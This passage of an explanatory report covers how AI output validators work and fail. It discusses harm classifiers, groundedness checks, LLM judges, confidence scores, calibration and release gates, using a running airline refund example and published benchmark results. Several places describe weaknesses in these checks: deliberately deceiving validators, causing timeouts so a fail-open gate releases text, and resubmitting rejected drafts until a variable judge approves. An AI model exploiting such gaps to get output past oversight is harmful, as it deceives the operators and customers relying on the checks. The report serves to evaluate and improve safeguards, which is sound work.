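| Ministral 3B (general model) | 96.1% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (strict setting) | 95.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.2 (general model) | 95.4% | 0.0% |
| Lakera Guard | 93.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 82.3% | 2.7% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 69.9% | 0.7% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 18.0% | 0.0% |

The top results are impressive, but the test was fairly easy because Waibl and colleagues left out borderline content, where a gate would have the most trouble. With only 300 harmless responses, a measured false alarm rate of zero is also consistent with a true rate of about 1.3%. Ministral's first place deserves extra caution because a model derived from the same company's work wrote the responses, and Ministral had scored suspiciously well in an early run on a related test. The researchers had another model paraphrase the texts to remove any telltale style.

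Average catch rates can hide large gaps between categories. Llama Guard 4 caught 95% of the responses about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but only 43% of those about academic cheating, plagiarism, credential fraud and spam.

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results for 18 classifiers. The 5,000 responses they checked came from four models, two of them altered to stop refusing harmful requests. The classifier with the best balance between the two types of error, YuFeng-XGuard 8B, missed 10.6% of the harmful responses and wrongly flagged 14.8% of the safe ones. Three language models labelled nearly all the responses as harmful or safe by majority vote, so some of these apparent errors may be labelling mistakes.

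ShieldGemma produced opposite results in the two tests. In *BELLS-O*, its 2B version flagged no harmless responses but missed most harmful ones, while Wu and colleagues found that ShieldGemma models blocked a lot of safe content. Different instructions or cut-offs could explain this, so a buyer can't assume a published rate will apply to its own set-up.

Wu and colleagues also compared the evidence classifiers gave for their verdicts with the passages annotators had marked. Even the best classifier scored only 13.7% for word overlap on final responses, so a reviewer who reads a classifier's explanation may be looking at the wrong part of the text.

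Sellers' own figures need more care. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compares systems with each one's cut-off set to flag no more than 5% of safe items. At that limit, the sellers' classifier caught 93.2% of harmful responses and the next best caught 65.7%. Fixing the false alarm rate suits customers whose staff can review only a limited number of items, but the sellers ran this comparison themselves.

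NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* presents the company's tests of its own product on 215 in-house conversations. NVIDIA reports that a chatbot with content filters detected 83% of policy violations, that adding two more types of filter raised this to 98.9%, and that the chatbot with no filters detected 75%. The unfiltered chatbot presumably scored this high because it refused many bad requests unaided, so the figures describe the whole system rather than the filters alone. NVIDIA gives no false alarm rate, which matters because, as Red Hat points out, a filter that blocks everything gets a perfect score on a test that contains only bad items.

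People can also deliberately deceive automated validators, and ordinary test results say little about how well a validator would hold up.

### Testing each claim against a source

A groundedness check compares a draft with the source it should rely on. It typically splits the draft into separate claims, finds the relevant passage for each one and decides whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. If any claim lacks support, the draft fails. Simpler versions judge whole sentences or the whole answer.

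For the airline's draft, the result might look like this:

| Claim | Policy page | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The fare is 20% below standard | Says the same | Supported |
| An $800 ticket would cost $620 | Implies $640 | Contradicted, if the checker does the sum |
| The fare covers international flights | Says the same | Supported |
| Customers can claim after travel | Says they must apply before | Contradicted |

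The false claim about international flights passes because the checker compares the draft only with the page, and the two agree. Designers limit the check this way on purpose. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) defines grounding as support from the evidence the system received, not truth in the world. It reasons that a system built to answer from documents is meant to do just that. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) also excludes outside knowledge from its definition.

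The outdated page would also make the validator reject a correct answer. If the generator had written that, since last week's change, the fare no longer covers international flights, the validator would have found a contradiction with the page. A better validator would only reject such answers more consistently. To prevent this error, the airline has to keep the page current or give the validator a second source, such as the live fare database.

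The splitting step can divide a text too little or too finely. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that its model sometimes treated a statement with several parts as one claim and approved it on partial evidence. A validator could make this mistake with the draft's last sentence, because the page supports its first half. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) notes that splitting too finely can remove context. If a reply said "the fare is available if you apply before you travel", a splitter might produce the claim "the fare is available" and lose the condition. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) points out that mistakes in the parts can carry through to the final verdict, and that studies disagree on whether splitting helps.

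Published accuracy is lower for checkers that look for unsupported content than for harm classifiers. *HalluGuard* (2025) reports that its checker caught 77.7% of unsupported content in RAGTruth, a collection of AI answers with human labels, with a false alarm rate of 9.3%. On a wider benchmark, the paper compares checkers by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the catch rate and the share of sound items that pass, so random guessing would score 50%. HalluGuard scored 75.7%, and the larger models listed, including GPT-4o and the specialised checker MiniCheck, all scored between about 74% and 77%.

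Two tests by people who did not make the checker give both its catch rate and its false alarm rate. *Tool Receipts* reports that a check based on similarity of meaning, a rival to the method the paper promotes, caught 52% of made-up statements with 18% false alarms, because it often flagged correct claims that were worded differently. Alpay and Alpay's test of Ministral 14B, which used a single question about support, amounts to a catch rate of 86%, but a third of the sound answers were also stopped.

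Another independent test, *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), reports only F1, which combines the catch rate with precision, the share of flagged items that are defective. It ran five detectors on four collections of answers. All five scored above 0.8 on a collection with artificial errors, and one reached 0.996. None scored above 0.7 on answers with naturally occurring errors. Scores also fell by 0.09 to 0.23 when the source was longer than 5,000 characters, or about two pages. A buyer should therefore give little weight to a demonstration that uses artificial errors and a one-page source.

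Some checkers err heavily towards caution. *MAM-AI* (2026), a paper on a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, used a detector called Lynx that caught almost every unsupported answer. But only 36% to 57% of the answers Lynx flagged were actually unsupported, because it also flagged refusals and incomplete answers. GPT-5 then re-read every flagged answer to separate the unsupported ones from the rest.

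Measured false alarm rates may be somewhat too high, because *Retromorphic Testing* found many unsupported passages in RAGTruth that the human annotators had not marked. When a checker correctly flags one of these passages, the flag is counted as a false alarm.

### LLM judges with a rubric

An LLM judge receives the draft, a set of written criteria and usually the source, and returns a verdict or a score, often with reasons. The criteria can cover things that are hard to express in code, such as whether a reply answers the customer's question or sounds cold.

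A judge given the policy page should catch the 90-day promise and may catch the wrong price. Without the page, it could still do the sum but couldn't check the airline's rule on late claims. General knowledge helps more in fields such as medicine, where a wrong treatment can conflict with what a model has learned, than it does with a claim window, where 90 days is as plausible as 30. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave a judge clinical texts in which doctors had labelled the errors, but no source to check them against. The judge caught 51.3% of the texts with errors at a false alarm rate of 10%.

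*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) describes an October 2026 experiment that measured how much checking the source matters. An AI model reviewed short financial briefs, each with nine figures from company filings. The defective briefs each had one wrong figure, such as a number from an earlier period or another company. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered every line.

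| Lookups allowed | Defects caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

Each row covers only 25 defective drafts, so the middle figures are rough. When limited to one lookup, the reviewer found the faulty line about twice as often as it would have by chance. But the model and the kinds of error were the same in every row, and the catch rate rose from 0% to 100% as the number of lookups increased.

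When the reviewer could choose how much to check, its choice depended on what Lijo told it about the drafts. In a set where 30% of the drafts were defective, a reviewer that knew the true rate let no wrong figures through. When Lijo told it that the rate was 3%, it made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and wrong figures got through in 22.5% of the briefs. The reviewer was following its instructions, which penalized both lookups and missed errors. At a rate of 3%, the penalty for checking everything would have been larger than the penalty it avoided. A warning to treat the 3% rate as unverified barely helped. In many reviews, the reviewer called the rate unverified and then checked nothing.

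Lijo tested only one model, so the result may not hold for others. But it suggests that a customer should ask a validator which claims it will look up, as well as which model it uses. The customer should also be careful about telling the validator how reliable the generator is.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested AI reviewers on much longer documents. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, ten in each, by altering some passages and deleting others. The errors ranged from faulty statistics to unjustified claims about cause and effect. The best single system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71, and the worst, a commercial service called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93.

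The study didn't measure false positives, so the results don't show how useful these reviews would be. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers and caught 71 planted errors. Many of the other comments may be valid criticisms of the original papers, but nobody checked. With its reasoning turned off, the model made 704 comments and caught 66 errors. An LLM judge decided which comments matched a planted error, and Litvak only spot-checked its decisions.

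All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement on pre-registration (a plan that researchers file before collecting data) and the assurance that the authors had reported all their measures. A careful human reviewer would be expected to ask about both, but no AI system asked about either.

### Why omissions are hard to see

A groundedness check tests only the claims in the draft, so it does not flag the airline's draft for saying nothing about a death certificate. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) points out that the same method gives a perfect score to a system that refuses every question, because a refusal contains no unsupported claims.

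An LLM judge can read the source as well as the draft, so in principle it could notice what the draft leaves out. Fox and colleagues tested this on notes of medical consultations that they had first corrected against the transcripts. They made pairs of notes that differed in one fact, which they had removed, added or altered in one note. They measured how often a judge with the transcript gave the flawed note the lower score, counting ties as half. Random guessing would score 0.5. Eight versions of the judge scored between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for missing ones.

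The judge did worse when it had only one note and no complete version to compare it with, as in real use. The best version that gave scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Two versions that gave yes-or-no verdicts flagged over 40% of the notes with omissions, but also about 32% of the complete notes.

Fox and colleagues suggest that the question "is anything missing?" doesn't point a model to a particular passage to examine. Their results fit this explanation, since rewording the question, repeating it eight times and optimising the prompt automatically all failed to produce a usable detector. Fox works for Composo, an AI evaluation company, but one of the judges that did badly is the company's own.

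In two tests, language models caught wrong content more often than missing content. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewed lists of acceptable answers that researchers had altered. They caught 71% to 86% of the wrong entries that had been added, but noticed only 10% to 15% of the correct entries that had been removed. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested models on flawed chains of reasoning. In repeated trials, the models identified contradictions every time and fabrications 95.6% of the time, but missing steps only 28.4% of the time.

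The choice of model makes some difference. Most of the judges in Fox and colleagues' study used one GPT model with its reasoning turned off. A Gemini model that could reason flagged about 20% of the notes with omissions, with false alarms below 4%. It was still much better at finding added or altered facts than omissions.

A more effective remedy is to have the validator list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one appears in the note, which gives it something specific to look for. When Fox and colleagues ran these as separate steps, they caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission, at a false alarm rate of 2.7%. A single prompt that told the model to do both caught 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms. According to *One note in three* (2026), a companion study, the single prompt caught 58.9% of the most serious omissions. Both methods failed when the note mentioned the missing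 fact elsewhere, for example when the examination findings were gone but the diagnosis still referred to them.

For the airline, this type of validator would list the conditions on the policy page and search the draft for each one. It would have a fair chance of detecting that the draft omitted the death certificate. But it would also mark the international flights as correct, because the outdated page still lists them.

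## What a confidence score means

Most of the validators described so far can return a number. Validators that record their verdicts on the Ethereum blockchain under a standard called ERC-8004 also return one, from 0 to 100. Its meaning depends on the service. A score of 92 might be the share of claims that a source supports, the share of models that agree, or a mark that starts at 100 and loses points for each fault. If the airline's validator gives a reply 92 out of 100, a manager would probably assume that 92 of every 100 replies with that score are fit to send, but suppliers often mean something else.

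### One number, several meanings

A Google Cloud service compares a text with reference passages and returns a support score between 0 and 1. According to Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*, the score "loosely approximates" the fraction of the text's claims that the passages support. One of Google's sample texts says that James Cameron directed *Titanic*, which is true, and that the film starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet, which is true only of Winslet. The text scores 0.54. The service treats each sentence as a single claim, so correctly naming Winslet does not raise the score.

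The airline's draft about bereavement fares made four claims, and the policy page supported two of them, which suggests a score of about 0.5. But the draft made those claims in two sentences, each with an error, so a service that counts sentences would score it near 0. Counting sentences can hide a serious mistake in a long reply. If 19 sentences are right and the twentieth wrongly says that customers can claim after travelling, the score will be about 0.95.

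AWS's grounding score is stricter or more lenient depending on which tier the customer chooses. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* explains that in the Classic tier, reasonable inferences and conversational phrases lower the score if the source doesn't contain them. The airline's reply could score lower for including "I'm sorry for your loss". The Standard tier allows for such phrases, so the same reply can get a different score there. AWS tells customers to retest their thresholds if they switch tiers. Customers on the Standard tier can also switch by accident, because AWS resets them to Classic if they update their settings without specifying the tier.

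AWS gives a separate score for relevance. If a user asks for the capital of Japan and the model replies that London is the capital of the UK, the reply is grounded in the source but irrelevant.

Other scores measure how closely a text's wording matches a reference answer. Microsoft offers several, including METEOR, which measures how many words and phrases the two share. "You can claim it after you travel" shares six of its seven words with "You can claim it before you travel", so it could score highly while telling the customer the opposite.

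A score can also describe one step of the check rather than its result. AWS's Automated Reasoning checks use several language models to translate a reply into formal logic. *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* defines confidence as the percentage of those models whose translations mean the same thing. If every model translated the airline's draft as allowing claims after travel, the service would return a confidence of 1.0 and the result "INVALID". A program that read only the confidence would release the false promise. Even a "VALID" result covers only the claims that the models translated.

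Harm filters use similar labels to rate two different things, likelihood and severity. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* uses none, low, medium and high for how likely a text is to be harmful, while Microsoft uses safe, low, medium and high for how bad the harm is. Microsoft's example of low-severity hate speech is "I hate you! You are so stupid." If AWS's filter classified this as an insult with high confidence, it would block the text at every filter strength except none. Microsoft's filter would let it through if set to flag only high-severity content.

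AWS and Microsoft also give their setting names opposite meanings. AWS's "low" strength blocks the least, because it blocks only what the filter is highly confident about. Microsoft's "low" threshold flags the most, because it flags everything of low severity or worse. Microsoft's table calls this the "least restrictive setting", which appears to be a mistake.

OpenAI defines the category scores of its moderation service as the model's confidence that a text or image contains a given type of content. Developers can easily mistake this for severity. One developer asks in the forum thread *Understanding category_scores moderation values* whether a sexual-content score of 50% means pornography or a woman in a short skirt. The score doesn't distinguish the two, since a model can be 99% sure that a picture is mildly suggestive. The forum post *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API* quotes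 an older description of the scores, which included a warning not to interpret them as probabilities. OpenAI's current description omits the warning, but OpenAI says that rules based on the scores may need recalibration as it upgrades the model.

A rubric mark is more like a school grade than a probability. The groundedness evaluator in Microsoft's *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) evaluators* uses an LLM to mark a reply from 1 to 5, with a default pass mark of 3. A 4 doesn't mean the reply is 80% likely to be sound. A stricter version, Groundedness Pro, returns only true or false.

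Verity AI, a small supplier, advertises a score from 0 to 100 based partly on deductions. Its sample reply loses 15 points for outdated statistics and 13 for a dead link, which leaves 72. Someone chose those penalties, and a 5-point penalty for the dead link would have raised the score to 80 without making the reply any more likely to be right.

### Where the numbers come from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. A simple confidence score averages the probabilities of the tokens the model chose. This is usually the geometric mean, which is the Nth root of the product of the N probabilities. If the airline's model gave "90" a probability of 0.90 and "days" a probability of 0.99, the score for "90 days" would be √(0.90 × 0.99), or about 0.94.

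The score measures how probable the wording was for the model, which is only loosely related to whether the statement is true. A model trained on many policies with a 90-day window will assign "90 days" a high probability, even if the policy in question has a different window. It might also give a true sentence a low score because the sentence could be phrased equally well in several ways.

Token probabilities can also make a judge's marks more fine-grained. Suppose an LLM judge gives a 70% probability to writing "4" and 30% to writing "5". The G-Eval method would use the weighted average, 4.3, instead of the mark the judge wrote. This requires a supplier that reveals the probabilities. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) notes that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them and that Google's Gemini stopped returning them at version 3.1 Pro. Of the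 three model families in that study, only OpenAI's GPT models still do.

A simpler method is to ask the model how confident it is, which works with any supplier. However, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. If nearly every reply gets a score of 99, the airline can't use the score to decide which replies to check.

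A confidence score can also come from agreement between answers. The airline could put the same question to its model ten times and score the reply 0.9 if nine of the ten answers matched. This costs about ten times as much as generating one answer, and the score measures consistency rather than truth. On 191 questions, Yorke's eight GPT-4o set-ups all agreed on a label that the human coders had not chosen, and this method would have scored each of those labels 1.0.

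A trained predictor is a small model that learns from thousands of the generator's old answers, each marked right or wrong by people or a grading program, to predict how new answers would be marked. It may use only the question, the source and the answer. If it has access to the generator, it can instead use the hidden state, the list of numbers the generator computes internally. The predictor can't be trained until there are labelled answers, and the labels determine what it predicts, so one trained on factual errors gives no useful estimate of whether a reply is abusive.

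An LLM judge's score also has to come from one of these methods. Most judges generate the score as text, so they can have the same problems as a generator that rates its own work.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

The airline can measure its validator's calibration by having people check past replies. Analysts usually sort the replies into bins by score and calculate the expected calibration error, or ECE:

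ECE = sum over bins of (share of replies in the bin) × |share that are sound − average score|.

Suppose the validator scores 50 replies at 0.9, of which 40 are sound, and another 50 at 0.6, of which 30 are sound. The 0.9 score is 0.1 too high, because only 80% of those replies are sound, and the 0.6 score is exactly right. Each group contains half the replies, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

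The expected calibration error (ECE) depends on the choice of bins, as *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out. For example, 50 replies might score 0.71, with 25 of them sound, and another 50 might score 0.79, with all of them sound. With ten bins, all 100 replies fall between 0.7 and 0.8. Their average score is 0.75 and 75 are sound, so the ECE is zero. With twenty bins, the two groups fall into different bins and the ECE is 0.21.

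The Brier score avoids bins. It takes each reply's score p and its outcome y, which is 1 if the reply is sound and 0 if it is defective, and averages the squared differences:

Brier = average of (p − y)².

Lower is better. A validator gets its best expected result by reporting the probability it really has, so it gains nothing by exaggerating. The score also splits into three parts:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

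Reliability is the average squared gap between the score and the share of sound replies in each bin, so a lower figure is better. Resolution measures how far the share of sound replies in each bin differs from the overall share, so a higher figure means the scores separate good replies from bad ones better. Uncertainty equals s(1 − s), where s is the overall share of sound replies, so the validator can't change it. The split into these three terms is exact when all replies in a bin have the same score, and approximate otherwise.

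Three imaginary validators show why the parts matter. Each scores the same ten replies, of which eight are sound and two are defective.

- Validator A gives every reply 0.8.
- Validator B gives five sound replies 1.0, and gives the other three sound replies and both defective ones 0.6.
- Validator C gives all eight sound replies 0.6 and both defective ones 0.2.

| | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier | ROC-AUC |
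|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| C | 0.36 | 0.136 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.136 | 1.00 |

Validator A scores all ten replies at 0.8, and eight of them are sound, so it is perfectly calibrated. But it is useless for deciding which replies to release, because a threshold of 0.8 releases all ten and a threshold of 0.9 releases none. Anyone who knew the overall share of sound replies could assign the same scores without reading them.

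Validator C has by far the worst calibration, but a threshold of 0.5 releases every sound reply and stops both defective ones. ROC-AUC measures this separation as the chance that a randomly chosen sound reply scores higher than a randomly chosen defective one, with ties counted as half. The Brier score ranks B ahead of C because it penalises C's overly low scores.

C's scores are easy to correct. Once the airline has checked enough replies, it can convert scores of 0.6 to nearly 1 and scores of 0.2 to nearly 0. Platt scaling, a common method, fits a smooth curve that changes the scores but keeps their order. No such conversion can make A's scores distinguish between replies, because all ten received the same score. A buyer who can't have both should therefore prefer discrimination to calibration.

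Suppliers may publish how well their scores rank content without publishing how well the scores are calibrated. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives a ranking measure for each category, the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1.0 is perfect. In tests from September 2024, the results ranged from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. The document doesn't include a calibration figure, so a developer can't tell how often texts that score 0.8 for threatening harassment actually contain it.

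Good calibration across all replies can also hide poor calibration on one topic. Suppose 100 of the airline's replies score 0.9 and 90 are sound. Eighty of them concern baggage, and 78 of those are sound. The other 20 concern bereavement fares, and only 12 of those are sound. The score is right on average, but a reply about bereavement fares that scores 0.9 has a 40% chance of being defective.

### How many answers a score can release

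Alves and Vermeersch, in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (November 2026), measured how these differences affect a release gate. They had Gemma 2, a small Google model with 2 billion parameters, answer 10,705 questions. About 98% came from SQuAD, a set of questions whose answers are short passages in a supplied text. The rest came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. An automatic grader compared the answers with reference answers and marked 81% correct.

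They then scored every answer in several ways. Their own method, the confidence score head, is a trained predictor with only 2,305 parameters that uses Gemma's hidden state after the last word of the answer. They also trained predictors that use only text, calculated token probabilities, had Gemma state its confidence, and had Gemma judge its own answers in a separate call. Laya, a model built to answer yes-or-no questions with a probability, also scored the answers. They did not measure agreement across repeated answers because generating them takes more compute.

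For each method, the researchers looked for the threshold at which at least 90%, 95% or 97% of the released answers would be correct, and recorded the share of answers that scored above it.

| Source of the score | ROC-AUC | ECE | Released at 90% | Released at 95% | Released at 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained head (hidden state) | 0.88 | 0.22 | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% |
| Trained predictor (text only, random forest) | 0.80 | 0.30 | 73.1% | 22.7% | 4.6% |
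| Token probabilities | 0.80 | 0.11 | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% |
| Laya | 0.74 | 0.07 | 57.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| LLM judge | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Stated confidence | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The methods with the lowest calibration error released the fewest answers at the 95% target. Much like validator A's scores, those from the LLM judge and the stated confidence cluster near the overall share of correct answers. Across all 10,705 answers, the judge's scores had only 13 distinct values and the stated confidence had 8. When thousands of answers share one score, a threshold either releases or stops all of them, and the judge's large groups contained too many errors to reach even 90% accuracy.

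Scores that don't cluster can still be a poor guide to what to release. Laya's scores covered a continuous range and were well calibrated, and its Brier score of 0.13 was the joint lowest before any correction. But too many of its highest-scored answers were wrong. A buyer who chose Laya over the trained head (0.16) for its lower Brier score could have released almost nothing at the 95% target.

The head's expected calibration error (ECE) was large because its scores were too low. Answers scored 0.53 or higher were 95% correct, so anyone who read 0.53 as a roughly even chance of being correct would have been badly wrong. Platt scaling cut the head's ECE from 0.22 to 0.006 and its Brier score to 0.09, the lowest of all the methods. It did not change how the head ranked the answers, so coverage stayed the same.

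For every 1,000 answers, the head's gate at the 95% target would release 621, of which about 31 would be wrong. The other 379 would go to reviewers, and 43% of those would be wrong. Reviewers would therefore receive about 84% of all wrong answers (the catch rate) and about 27% of all correct ones (the false alarm rate). The best text-only predictor would send reviewers 773 answers, of which only 24% would be wrong.

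Token probabilities reached a ROC-AUC of 0.80 only because Alves and Vermeersch averaged them over the answer alone. When they included the explanatory sentence and formatting that Gemma also wrote, the ROC-AUC fell to 0.64. In a longer reply, predictable words could similarly outweigh the few that matter, such as "after you travel", in the average.

The thresholds had been chosen on the same answers used to measure the results, which can make a method look better than it is. When each threshold was instead chosen on nine-tenths of the answers and tested on the remaining tenth, the head's coverage barely changed, at 61.9%. But one of the text-only predictors, with its threshold set for 97% accuracy, reached only 94.2%, so its error rate was nearly twice the intended rate.

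The drop was much larger on new material. A further test used the same scorers, without retraining, on 8,724 questions from six other collections, which included biomedical questions, film plots and school textbooks. Gemma answered 65% of these correctly. The head still ranked answers well, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.82, but at the 95% target it could release only 20.7% of them. No other method could release more than 0.4%. The 20.7% is a best case, because it relies on a new threshold chosen using the correct answers to the new questions. With the original cut-off of 0.5, the accuracy of the released answers fell from 95% to 88%, so the escape rate more than doubled.

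Part of the drop comes from Gemma making more mistakes, since a gate has to be stricter when more of the answers reaching it are wrong. The head's scores also separated right answers from wrong ones less clearly. The data can't show how much each factor contributed.

The study strongly supports measuring coverage directly, but its figures may not apply to other systems. Gemma generated the answers, judged them and supplied the stated confidence. It has only 2 billion parameters, which makes it a weak judge, and a larger model might do far better. On the 164 TruthfulQA answers, the judge had a slightly higher ROC-AUC than the head (0.66 against 0.62), but the sample was too small to show which was better. Most of the other answers were short phrases from a supplied text, which are easier to grade than a three-sentence reply about refunds. Alves and Vermeersch work for Egen AI, the consulting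 company that funded the study, and their code isn't public.

The head is also hard to combine with independent validation because it reads the generator's internal state, which companies that sell access to proprietary models generally don't expose. An outside validator that receives only the airline's draft would need a text-only method, and the best of those released 22.7% of answers, compared with 62.1% for the head.

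### Results from larger models

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested whether larger models know when they are right. They asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each, and had the models state the probability that each answer was correct. Someone who guessed at random among the four options and always stated 25% would get a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last at 0.367, behind Google's older 2.5 models. Nearly all of its stated probabilities were close to 25% or between 80% and 100%.

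A Brier score also rewards a model for answering correctly, so these figures don't only measure how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. If it had stated 82.7% every time, as validator A would, its Brier score would have been 0.143, so varying its confidence improved the score by a little over a quarter. A human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, got 70.5% right. A constant 70.5% would have scored 0.208, and the volunteer scored 0.105, an improvement of about half. One volunteer is a very small sample, but on this comparison the person had a better sense of which of their answers were right.

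The questions may also have made it easy for a model to tell when to doubt its answer. A quarter of them were deliberately unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. A model can recognise such a question and state 25% confidence. When a model writes the wrong claim period in a refund policy, there is no similar sign that it should doubt what it wrote.

Hsiao tested models as judges, which is closer to a validator's job. The judges read a text, gave a true-or-false verdict on its quality and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. Hsiao then added to the prompt a warning that the judge had been consistently overconfident in the past and an instruction to argue for both verdicts before choosing. With both additions, Claude Sonnet 4.5's calibration error on 2,700 tests of factual accuracy fell from 8.9% to 3.8%, and its scores spread more evenly across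 the range. Newer models became better calibrated with little loss of accuracy in their verdicts, but models from before 2025 lost significant accuracy.

Hsiao also compared stated confidence with G-Eval's token probabilities on GPT models, using summaries rated by experts. From GPT-5.2 onwards, stated confidence was more reliable than token probabilities for the more subjective qualities, such as relevance, on which the experts disagreed. This contradicts the usual advice to prefer token probabilities and suggests that Gemma's stated confidence was nearly random partly because the model is small.

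A wide spread of scores doesn't show that a validator can tell correct content from incorrect content, because random scores would also be widely spread. If two sentences in a prompt can more than halve the calibration error, a supplier can change what a score of 0.9 means by editing a prompt that its customers never see.

Neither study reports how many answers a gate could release at a fixed accuracy, and neither tested OpenAI's GPT-6 models. There is therefore no published figure for the strongest models of 2026 to compare with the 0.5% of answers that Gemma's judge could release at the 95% target. Judges that use those models probably do better, but a low calibration error wouldn't prove it, because Gemma's judge also had a low calibration error.

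## How a score becomes an approval or a refusal

A validator's score has no effect until the customer's software converts it into a status. The customer, in this case an airline, has to choose a threshold, decide what each status permits, and decide what is allowed when a reply never receives a score.

### Statuses and the moves between them

There is no standard set of statuses. AWS's check returns one of two actions, and the AGO quality gate uses four statuses. A gate with human reviewers and changing policies needs about seven.

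| Status | Meaning | Possible next status |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | The validator has not returned a result | Approved, sent to review, rejected, withheld |
| Sent to review | The text is waiting for a person | Approved, approved with changes, rejected, withheld |
| Approved | The text may go out as it stands | Expired |
| Approved with changes | A reviewer edited the text, and only the edited version may go out | Pending (to check the edit), expired |
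| Rejected | The validator or a reviewer found a defect | None; a new draft starts as pending |
| Withheld | Nobody could reach a decision, for example because evidence was missing | Pending, sent to review |
| Expired | The approval has lapsed | Pending |

A rejected text should not become approved on a second attempt. Otherwise, software could resubmit it until an LLM judge approved it, since the judge's verdict can vary from run to run. A judge that wrongly approves a defective reply 20% of the time has a 67% chance of approving it at least once in five independent attempts. A withheld text should not become approved just because a deadline passes. If the text expires, it needs a fresh check even if its wording is the same.

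Rejected and withheld texts both stay unpublished, but only a rejection is evidence that the generator made a mistake.

"Approved with changes" can also mislead, because a reviewer may have changed something that was already correct. If the airline counted every edit as a caught defect, it would overestimate how many errors its reviewers find. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) recommends recording separately whether a reviewer corrected an error, accepted an error, needlessly changed a correct output or passed on a case they could not settle.

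### What "approved" asserts

An approval means that a text met the threshold when a particular validator checked it against a particular set of rules. It doesn't mean that the text is true, complete or lawful, because each validator checks only for certain defects. The threshold also lets some of those defects through. If the airline sets it so that 95% of released replies are sound, it expects one approved reply in twenty to be wrong.

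The status should also show whether a person approved the text or it passed on its score alone. Under the EU's labelling rule, for example, only human review can exempt an AI-written article from being labelled. A publisher that used one "approved" status for both cases couldn't tell which articles needed a label.

### When the validator does not answer

If a validator times out or crashes, a gate that fails open releases the item, and a gate that fails closed holds it. In Zeloni and colleagues' AGO gate, each rule has its own time limit and its own fail-open or fail-closed setting. The gate also records every run of a rule, so a timeout appears in the results and isn't mistaken for a check that wasn't needed.

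Whether to fail open or closed depends on how much harm a delay would do. The airline should fail closed on refund promises, because a customer can usually wait an hour for an answer about a fare. It could fail open on a check of tone. A passenger whose flight leaves tonight can't wait, so the airline could send a fixed message, approved in advance, with a phone number.

The average defect rate may understate the risk of releasing replies when a check times out, because timeouts don't necessarily happen at random. Replies based on long sources probably take longest to check, and in one test the detectors also performed worse on long sources. Someone could also try to cause a timeout to get a harmful text through.

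Failing closed creates a backlog. If the airline writes 100 replies an hour, a seven-hour outage leaves 700 on hold. If staff then approve them in bulk, the replies go out effectively unchecked, just later than if the gate had failed open.

### Choosing a threshold by cost

Suppose a review costs the airline $4 in staff time and an escaped defect costs it $40 on average. If a reply has a probability p of being sound, releasing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × $40. Review is cheaper when this is more than $4, which is the case when p is below 0.90. In general,

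threshold = 1 − (cost of a review / cost of an escape).

*Act or Escalate?* (2026) proves that this is the only threshold that minimises the expected cost. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies the same rule to an answer with a 30% chance of a fault. The answer should go to review if a review costs 20% of the loss from a fault, but should be released if it costs 40%.

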